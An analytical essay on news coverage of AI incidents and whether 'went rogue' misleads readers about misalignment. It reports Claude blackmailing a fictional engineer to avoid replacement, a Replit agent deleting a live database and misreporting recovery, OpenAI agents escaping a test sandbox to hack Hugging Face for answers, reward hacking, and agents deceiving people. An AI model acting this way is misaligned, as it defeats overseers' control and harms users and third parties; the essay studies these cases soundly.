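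Since Tay, companies had begun selling agents, which gave reporters more actions to describe, and AI systems had begun producing fluent explanations of what they had done, which reporters could quote. But tracing four stories from the first account to the headline shows that their wording came from several sources.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a system card, a long document about how it had tested the model. In one test, Claude played an assistant at a fictional company with access to its emails. The emails implied that the company was about to replace Claude with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.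 It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said its successor was more capable and shared its values.

Anthropic said in the same passage that it had built the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given more options, Claude strongly preferred milder tactics, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84 percent therefore measures how often Claude chose blackmail when testers had removed those milder options, not how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

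The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and the "if" at least shows that the finding is about how the system behaves under some condition. TechCrunch wrote that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", as though engineers had tried. *Fortune* used the past tense, writing that Claude "threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down". Someone who read only that headline would reasonably think the fictional engineer, affair and shutdown were real. All three articles explained that the blackmail happened in a test.

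A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, of 16 models from several developers. This time an AI system that handled a fictional firm's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Readers of the May headlines could have thought the blackmail was specific to Claude, because Anthropic had until then reported only on its own models.

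Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, and warned that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. That could mean that tests understate the danger, but that interpretation depends on taking the model's statements about its beliefs at face value.

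The vocabulary for this story came from Anthropic, which used the words "blackmail" and "insider threat", a security term for an employee who harms the employer. The headlines were accurate that Claude wrote the threats, but they left out that Anthropic's staff had invented every other character in the scenario.

### The agent that "panicked"

The second story involved a real database. Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and posting about it. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database of the app he was building, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

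Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted screenshots of its replies. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had "destroyed months of work". At his request, it rated the damage 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes.

PC Gamer quoted the tool's output about panicking in its headline. Tom's Hardware wrote that the platform "goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company database". The "rogue" wording came from the customer, Lemkin, who had written on X that Replit had gone rogue. "Entire company database" overstates the loss, because the data belonged to one app he had been building for little more than a week.

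Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and gave a plainer account. He said the agent had deleted live data during development work, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, and would add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Those remedies suggest that the deletion happened because Replit had let an agent work on new code with the power to erase live data. This is very close to the dental case, and a reporter could have used Masad's own words to support a lead that blamed the company. Business Insider put his apology first in its headline, but added that the agent had wiped a "code base" (it had deleted data, not code) and "lied about it".

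### Why a chatbot's confession is weak evidence

The agent's statement that it panicked is very weak evidence of why it deleted the data. A language model writes a reply by repeatedly choosing words that are likely to follow the text so far. Here, that text included the deletion of a database and an angry customer's demand for an explanation, and people who have to explain such a mistake often apologise and say they panicked. The model had access to a record of the commands it had run but not of the calculations that produced them, so any motive it offered was a reconstruction.

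Lemkin was able to check two of the agent's other statements, and both were wrong. It said months of work had been lost, but the project was far too new for that. It also said he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version, but he tried and it worked. If a source gets facts like these wrong, a reporter has little reason to trust it about a feeling that nobody can check.

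Experiments have also found that language models can misdescribe how they reached an answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for the choice, hardly ever mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

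Such statements can still be useful, as Grok's roughly correct remark about its instructions showed. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that in only about a fifth of trials, Claude Opus 4.1 could identify a concept that researchers had planted in its internal activity. A reporter can treat a chatbot's explanation as a tip, then ask the company for the command log and the permissions the agent had. Reasoning that a model writes out before it acts can be incomplete, but it is usually better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because investigators can compare it with what the model did next.

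### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and was testing how well the models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

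OpenAI titled its post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title makes the companies the actors and the break-in an "incident" that they are dealing with together. In the post, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but it did not call them rogue. Cyber Daily stayed close to this account, quoting the post and describing the attacker as one of OpenAI's agents. A week later, a Fortune (2026) reporter compared Hugging Face's 23-page account of the break-in to a "sci-fi novel" about "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

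The company gave a much fuller explanation on August 26 in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is fair as a description of the attack, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to go after Hugging Face. One agent had even written in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But the same document describes several things that people at OpenAI did or failed to do beforehand:

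- They set a test that instructed the models to hack, and it included tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in came from those 198.
- They trained the main model in a way that reinforced a similar kind of cheating. OpenAI noticed this only when it reviewed the training records afterwards.
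- An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed.

The agents did not benefit. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring would also check how they had found the answer.

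News outlets could therefore focus on what OpenAI did or on what its models did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the company. It reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* focuses on a single rogue agent, although OpenAI had attributed the break-in to a combination of models. In August, Fortune (2026) combined the two approaches. Its headline covered both what OpenAI's agents had done and what OpenAI had left out of its report, and the article called the episode a "rogue AI incident".

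OpenAI's July post mentioned neither the June alert nor the sightings in May, so nobody could have written the Axios headline from it. OpenAI had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the break-in, but *Fortune* reports that it limited them to the events of July 7 to 13, so their work was unlikely to reveal the earlier warnings. Reporters who wanted to hold the company responsible for missing those warnings had to wait five weeks for the company to disclose them.

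Some of the vocabulary may have come from the agents. OpenAI reported that they sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". By late September, MIT Technology Review was writing about a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had escaped and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Although this wording presents the agents as the actors, the article was mainly about how the law should hold companies liable when they lose control of their agents.

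OpenAI made further disclosures in September, including cases in which its agents had accessed Australian and American government databases. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the systems had been doing "relatively mundane data collection" and "resorted to hacking techniques" when they had trouble getting the data. On September 25, OpenAI wrote on X that agents in its research environment had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". In 53 cases, the data included images that people had uploaded. Here OpenAI itself gives a machine-as-actor account, which reads as though the agents had let the company down, although it was running them and had given them the images.

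Higgins argues that "rogue" excuses OpenAI, because a rogue agent does something forbidden and nobody seems to have forbidden what these agents did. Whether the word misleads readers is a larger dispute, but he has little evidence that the agents were unrestricted. He infers it mainly from a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned the agents' "use of internet access". In the Hugging Face case, at least, OpenAI had tried to block that access.

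### The school in Minab

In these three stories an AI system had done what the headlines described, if only in a test, but that is much less clear in the fourth. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Within days a claim spread online that Claude had chosen the target. Memo Daily's *When The Machine Takes The Fall* notes that MIT Technology Review later remarked on how readily people blamed Claude.

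This Week in Worcester, a local news site, was an early source of the claim that AI contributed to the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A forum user, apolloartemis, shared its article under the cautious headline *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*. The article offered only an "immediate theory" that an AI program had relied on old intelligence. It also quoted a Defense Department logistics programmer, who said the department had been making more use of "a Claude-based system". Defense One (2026) replied that this misdescribed Claude's role, because Claude was one component of Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The popular version of the story left out both the uncertainty and Maven.

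Claude's name was already in the news. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites reports that American forces had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. When Futurism asked whether AI had played any part in the strike, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it, which left room for speculation. There was still no confirmation either way in late March, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), although the American commander had said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

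Some journalists objected to the focus on AI before the evidence was in. On March 8, The Philadelphia Inquirer's column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) argued that the debate about AI was obscuring the guilt of the Americans responsible. Three days later, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to old targeting data, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed the finding to technology readers. Officials told the *Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A *Washington Post* investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted also found that an intelligence error on the target list was the likely cause.

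Later reports showed that several people had had a chance to correct that error. According to The Decoder's summary of *Los Angeles Times* reporting, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but flagged it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. A letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, said the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. CNN reported, according to Common Dreams, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the database was badly out of date.

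Albergotti concluded that humans were to blame, and added that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because an internet search would have turned up the school. The second claim is weak because software that relies only on an outdated database will repeat its errors, which seems to be roughly what happened. In October, EconoTimes reported on a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the military's internal review said that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

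The public may therefore have been only partly wrong to blame AI. People first blamed AI for human failures, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, people also trusted an automated system too much, as the safety driver did in Tempe. The specific charge against Claude remains unsupported. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven, but neither account shows that Claude picked the school.

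The charge has nevertheless entered the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published an AI-generated summary on March 18, the day Albergotti's article appeared. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", had "caused a fatal targeting error". A June entry, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), was only slightly more careful. It said it was unclear how the military had used Claude but kept the accusation in its title. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, which covers the same event, names no product in its title and hedges with "purportedly" and "reportedly". Researchers who count failures from the OECD's entries could record Claude as the cause of this one.

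The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* discusses a contrite statement from Claude resembling a confession. The statement placed the school in Tehran, although it was in Minab, a 16-hour drive away, and gave the toll as 170 children, although many of the dead were adults. A public chatbot has no record of what the military's copy did, so its apology is even weaker evidence than the Replit agent's account of panicking. The magazine was right to check the details, but it also referred to the missiles that Claude "directs", which is a bigger claim than any of the reporting supports.

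### Who supplied the wording

| Story | Source of the wording | Actor in the popular version | Fit with the known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude | Claude wrote the threats, but testers had invented the situation and removed the other options |
| Replit, July 2025 | The customer and the agent's own text | The agent | The agent deleted the data, but Replit had given it the power to, and nothing supports "panicked" |
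| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mostly OpenAI, with "rogue" added in the coverage | The agents | The agents broke in without instructions, but OpenAI had switched off safeguards and missed warnings |
| Minab, February 2026 | A local report, then people online | Claude | No public evidence shows that Claude chose the school |

Navaroli blames the problem partly on journalists who borrow the companies' humanising language. That explains "blackmail" and partly explains the Hugging Face coverage. It doesn't explain "rogue", a word that a customer applied to Replit and that OpenAI avoided in its first account. It explains the Minab story least well, because Anthropic had no reason to want its product blamed for a massacre.

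In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Navaroli. A newsroom that followed this rule would cut "panicked", but it could still print "Claude selected the target", which attributes no feelings and is the least supported claim in the four stories. The AP's other advice, to explain what a system does and who built it, would have been more useful for that claim. In the first days after the strike, though, the Pentagon would not tell reporters whether it had used AI. South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. By late October the government still had not published them.

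## Does saying that AI "went rogue" mislead readers about misalignment?

On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press told writers on the X account of its Stylebook, a guide that many American newsrooms follow, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It asked writers to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. Columbia Journalism Review reported a month later that the AP wanted journalists to describe a system's function and performance instead, and to identify its makers and the people it might affect.

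Most of this advice was old. The AP's first guidance on AI, from August 2023, already warned journalists against giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In May 2026 the AP added an entry for "AI agent". It describes agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). An AP reporter may therefore write that an agent acted, but not that it wanted anything.

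"Went rogue" contains none of the four verbs in the AP's post, but it does suggest a person who used to obey. Systems are usually misaligned because of how people built, trained or deployed them. The phrase misleads readers if it gives them the wrong idea of why a system is misaligned or what it is likely to do next.

### The case for the AP's advice

The main complaint about mental verbs is that they hide the choices of the people who made the system. Navaroli wrote in 2024 that AI companies escape accountability for flaws in their designs by presenting their products as human, and in her 2026 column she argues that journalists who borrow this language add to the problem. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, make a similar case in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They object even to a phrase as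 mild as "ChatGPT helps the students", because it treats the system as an agent and so obscures what the people who build and use it are doing.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. His test also works on news stories. If an editor replaces "panicked" with "G0034" in a story about the Replit agent, nothing else in the story shows that the agent panicked.

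*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* describes a case in which a mental verb drew attention away from OpenAI. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum, came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that he had found a way to travel faster than light. The chatbot told him he was fine when he showed signs of distress, and he went to hospital several times with manic episodes. Some coverage focused on a message in which ChatGPT seemed to "admit" its part in this. The essay holds that the real story was OpenAI's failure to put basic safety measures in place.

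Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, applies the argument to the Hugging Face break-in. He points to the disabled safeguards and the tasks that may have been impossible, and adds that OpenAI gave the models no way to quit and left them a route to the internet through a tool that fetched software packages. He prefers "off leash" to "rogue".

OpenAI did make those choices, and they explain why the agents were able to break in, but they explain less well why the agents did so. Even if OpenAI is at fault, people will still want to know why the agents acted as they did. The missing safeguards only partly explain a message that Salvaggio himself reproduces, in which one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

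Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, argues that the phrase is also convenient for companies, because a public that believes agents are autonomous will hold people less responsible for them. Experiments can test this claim about readers. Ahmed also quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which no one will say whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user is responsible. Crawford's list doesn't include the machine, so companies can apparently avoid blame without anyone humanising the software.

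Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest replacements for common phrases, such as "success condition" for "goal". This is better in a story about a test, because a person has to set a success condition, and a reporter can ask who set it.

They would also change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT". Assigning agency to the people using a system is fine for homework, but it can seriously misplace blame when the system fails. In the dental case, it produces "the manager used the agent to delete 4,000 records". This blames the user, unfairly if she never meant to delete them. The reporter would need to assign agency to the software company instead, which the earlier article by Bender and Inie allows because it covers builders as well as users.

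They admit that some of their replacements are clunky. They currently suggest replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which few headline writers are likely to adopt.

### Replies from inside the AI companies

In *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, Landymore (2026) collected three replies to the AP from people who work for AI companies and disagreed with all three.

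Alan Rozenshtein, of Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs "clearly think and understand". In his view, a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as OpenAI's models had.

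Shevlin and Ball both reject the AP's advice, but their reasons don't fit together well. Shevlin argues that a writer can use "understand" without believing that the machine literally understands, whereas Ball believes that it does. Ball's evidence also supports only two of the AP's four verbs. Solving a hard problem is a good reason to say that a system thinks, in at least one ordinary sense of the word, but it is little evidence of whether the system feels or wants anything, and "want" is the verb that matters most in stories about rogue agents.

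The AP could easily satisfy Rozenshtein. In its 2023 guidance, as Meir summarised it, the AP told journalists what language to avoid without stating what machines lack. An editor with no view on machine minds can still cut "wanted" from a story because nobody has shown what the word refers to.

Shevlin's argument is harder to answer, because people do say that a car doesn't want to start, and no one is fooled. But the ethicist Joanna Bryson thinks chatbots are different. In Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, she says that human metaphors are normal for a car or a ship, but that we have to suppress them when a thing gets too close to being human. Moviegoers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, but a newspaper reader may not know whether a chatbot can want something, so it doesn't help that reader much if the writer doesn't mean the words literally.

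Companies can also exploit the ambiguity by using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefiting from what the public takes it to mean, and falling back on the technical sense when someone objects. The blog post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* quotes a paper that calls this "glosslighting". The defence that readers don't take mental verbs literally is weaker if the seller profits when they do.

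Where people work is a poor guide to how they reply. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) maps an earlier round of the same dispute, which began in late August when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face incident as the rise and fall of secret AI "civilizations". At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide", while Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. At OpenAI, Sam Altman called the technology a tool, while a researcher known as Roon argued that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Hurley found more agreement at Anthropic.

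### Goals as a way to predict

Shevlin's warning about passivity is about prediction, and philosophers have a well-known argument for it. Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. People use physics to predict how a rock will fall. They use design to predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time, because someone built it to do that. For some things, it works better to assume they have goals and beliefs and ask what it would make sense for them to do. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

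His usual example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move by working through its program, but a player who assumes that it "wants" to win can predict that it will try to save its queen, even without believing that it minds losing.

Calling an AI failure a "malfunction" treats the system like an alarm clock, a device whose behavior people predict from its design. Readers learn that the system has stopped doing what its maker designed it to do, so they can no longer rely on the design to predict it, but they don't learn what to use instead. For example, someone who hears only that a chess computer has malfunctioned has no idea what it will play, but if they also hear that a faulty training run has left it trying to lose, they can predict most of its moves.

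Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separate "as-if" descriptions of this kind from stronger claims about consciousness, understanding or moral competence, each of which needs its own evidence. As a reason for caution, they cite an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Because people attribute goals so easily, a description like "it wanted to escape" can sound natural whether or not it predicts anything.

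Goal words therefore need justification, and McDermott's test is one way to check whether they have it. "The agents were trying to get the answers" passes because the agents kept finding new routes to the same thing, including a break-in at another company. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth comparing agents to water finding its way down a slope, a useful reminder that a process can reach an end without having a mind. But water never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley on the other side, and the agents' detours were roughly like that climb.

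Emotion words usually don't help readers predict how an AI system will behave. Saying that an agent deleted a database because it "panicked" implies that it would behave better when calm, and there is no reason to believe that. The AP's rule treats "want" and "feel" alike, although "want" can help readers make such predictions and "feel" almost never does.

Some critics of AI headlines don't distinguish claims about a model's motives from reports of its behaviour. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the privacy group EPIC, lists "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" alongside "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". The first headline attributes a motive, self-preservation, that a test of behaviour can't easily establish. The second mostly reports what the model did when testers gave it the opportunity, though it would be better if it mentioned the test.

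These events are also very hard to describe without goal words. Alex Mallen, of Redwood Research, told Axios that agents aren't human but that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the Hugging Face incident in any other way. The critics use such words too. Salvaggio writes that the models left notes "meant to be read by other models". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) revisits a test in which GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a captcha by claiming to be visually impaired, a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold as a warning. The article rightly notes that human testers had prompted GPT-4 with the idea that its worker could solve captchas, but it says they did so when the AI "forgot what it was doing".

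### One failure in three wordings

Suppose a software company trains a coding assistant on thousands of programming problems. Another program checks each solution, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a pass. For a few hundred problems, the company carelessly left the expected answers in a file the assistant can open. Copying them earns a pass, so training strengthens copying.

A payroll firm then asks the assistant to rewrite a slow program that calculates overtime. The firm's checks cover 40 sample employees. The assistant writes code that looks up the correct figures for those 40 and makes a rough guess for everyone else. Every check passes, and that Friday 600 people get the wrong pay. Here are three possible leads:

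- "A glitch in an AI coding assistant left 600 workers with the wrong overtime pay on Friday."
- "An AI coding assistant wanted to cheat on a test, and 600 workers got the wrong overtime pay on Friday."
- "A software company trained its AI coding assistant to pass tests, and the assistant learned to copy the answers, which left 600 workers with the wrong overtime pay on Friday."

One way to compare them is to ask what a reader would expect to happen if the payroll firm moved its answers to a locked folder.

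A reader of the "glitch" lead would expect the problem to go away. The lead is right to fault the product and to avoid implying that the machine schemed. But the assistant did what training had reinforced rather than malfunctioning, and it may well take another shortcut if one passes the checks. "Glitch" also suggests that better versions will have fewer such problems, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they receive.

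Someone who read that the assistant "wanted to cheat" would expect it to look for another way to pass. That is a better prediction, and it is the main thing this lead gets right about misalignment. But the reader might also assume that the assistant knew the rule, as a person who wants to cheat does, and that it might go on to steal from the payroll or hold a grudge about the lock. Nothing in the story supports any of that. The assistant may have had no information that copying was forbidden, since copying had simply worked in training.

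In other cases "cheat" is easier to defend. The agent that called its attack outside the "intended scope" had at least stated the rule before breaking it. A reporter with a log like that can quote it and fairly write that the agent "cheated". "Wanted to" still adds a motive that may not appear in the log.

The third lead supports the same prediction as the second and also explains it. A reader could work out that the assistant will probably take shortcuts wherever they pass, that other customers have the same problem, and that the company needs to change what it rewards in training. The economist Christian Catalini made much the same point when he criticised Patel's account of OpenAI's agents. According to Axios, he objected that the account hid the real cause, the training. He saw "no evil intent" in models that were solving the kind of problem their makers had repeatedly trained them on.

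This lead also has drawbacks. It is about twice as long as the first, and readers could wrongly think "trained to pass tests" means the company wanted its assistant to copy. The reporter also needs to know what happened in training. On Friday night, perhaps nobody outside the company knows that, and possibly nobody inside it. OpenAI learned what its training had reinforced only after the Hugging Face break-in. An honest first-day version might be "A software company's AI coding assistant copied the answers to a test instead of doing the calculation", followed by a sentence on whether the company would explain why.

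Bender and Inie suggest writing "success condition", which helps with part of this story. The software company's success condition was a passed check, but it needed working code. The term helps less with what the assistant did afterwards. The payroll firm wanted correct pay for everyone, while the assistant's code served a different end that no one at the firm had chosen. "Goal" is a short word for that end, as long as the writer explains where it came from.

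### Naming the machine and the company together

In the third lead, the assistant is the subject of "learned" and the company is the subject of "trained", and neither obscures the other. The "glitch" lead uses no mental verbs, but it doesn't mention the company. Whether a writer follows the AP's rule about verbs therefore doesn't determine whether the sentence names the company.

A sentence can describe an AI system as acting without excusing the company that built it. Matthew Kenney argued on X that anthropomorphic language shifts blame from the company to an abstract entity, but his own summary, quoted by Hurley, was "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF" (Hugging Face). The system is the subject of "hacked", yet no one could read the sentence as an excuse for OpenAI.

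The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has suggested something similar for chatbots' own wording. FlowingData quotes a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill in which he objects to ChatGPT apologising that it won't be able to help with a request. He would have it state that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Users would then learn what the system does and who decided that it should, two of the four things the AP asked for.

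News coverage "hides the maker's choices", then, mostly by leaving out the maker. Mental verbs may make that omission easier to miss because "it wanted to" feels like a complete explanation, though "glitch" feels fairly complete too.

Saying that an AI "went rogue" is also misleading because it implies that the system was obedient until something changed. The coding assistant had been copying answers since training, and the payroll firm was the first company harmed by this.

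The word also suggests a lone exception. Salvaggio's most useful point is that the 1,200 agents are "*one model, run 1,200 times.*" This simplifies slightly, since two models took part, but about 95 percent of the agents came from one of them. Copies of a model have the same training, so if one takes a forbidden shortcut, the others are likely to do so in similar conditions. A reader who hears about "a rogue agent" could reasonably conclude that the other 1,199 were fine.

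"Rogue" does convey that the system did something its operators had not authorised, which is close to the definition of misalignment and which "glitch" leaves out. The phrase therefore describes the behaviour roughly correctly but misrepresents its cause and how widespread the problem is. It may do little harm in a headline if the article explains the training, but it misinforms readers if the story offers no other explanation.

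### When the correction misleads

People who object to "rogue" sometimes replace it with a description that also gets misalignment wrong. Ahmed quotes Seth telling the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is hard to accept if Seth meant the incident that Ahmed goes on to describe. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing agents that ran on Anthropic's Mythos model. One of them tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The institute said it had never before seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

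People set the task, chose the tools and trained the model, so they remain responsible. But if the agent had only been following instructions, the remedy would be to give better instructions. Misalignment is a problem because a system can carry out an instruction in ways nobody asked for, as the coding assistant did.

*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* goes further and states that ChatGPT "doesn't have behavior. It has outputs." That may be a sensible rule for writing about a chatbot's apologies, but it is no use for writing about misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a propensity for *behaviours* that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The threat and the malicious code were both outputs, but the code could have damaged other people's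 software.

Another confusion is between misalignment and consciousness. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) criticises the press for its coverage of an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the risk of extinction. It describes the fear as software that will "gain full human-level awareness" and kill everyone, and replies that there is no evidence software is about to become aware. That may well be true, but a warning about misalignment doesn't depend on awareness. The coding assistant can get 600 people's pay wrong without being aware, and a more powerful system could do something much worse without being aware either. Bode also complains that the warnings "anthropomorphize software", but Bode's own account is what makes them about awareness.

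### How the public pictures AI

Bode is one columnist, but the most detailed evidence of what the wider public believes about AI comes from a study of metaphors, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and explain their answer. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors.

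No single comparison for AI dominated. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent), followed by an assistant and a robot (8 percent each). Some who chose a robot mentioned the Terminator. Only 0.5 percent called AI a thief.

A person's metaphor for AI may affect how they explain its failures. If they see AI as a calculator, a wrong answer means it is broken or someone pressed the wrong button, which leaves room for malfunction and misuse but little for misalignment. If they see it as an assistant, a bad result might mean laziness or disloyalty, and "went rogue" would seem a natural description. These are guesses, because Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, not why it fails.

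Two of the less common metaphors come closer to misalignment. About 4 percent of people compared AI to a genie or another magical being. In many stories a genie grants the literal words of a wish but defeats its purpose, which fits a system that passes the test but gets the pay wrong fairly well. But the researchers report that people who chose the genie were mainly thinking of its seemingly magical abilities. Another 2 percent compared AI to an animal, and some of them described training a dog with rewards. That comparison fits the coding assistant too, because rewards can teach a dog habits its owner never intended, such as begging at the table.

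During the study, Americans increasingly described AI as human-like, according to a version of AnthroScore, the pronoun-based measure. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, and comparisons to a computer or search engine became rarer. The researchers also scored each answer's warmth by how close it was in meaning to words such as "friendly". Warmth rose by 41 percent, while a similar score for competence fell by 8 percent.

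Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that giving machines intentions and emotions can exaggerate the threat from them. The metaphor study complicates this common worry, because the more human-like answers tended to be warmer. People who think of AI as a person may imagine a kind one, and then the danger is that they trust it too much. Those who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less, though the correlation can't show whether the metaphor or the trust came first.

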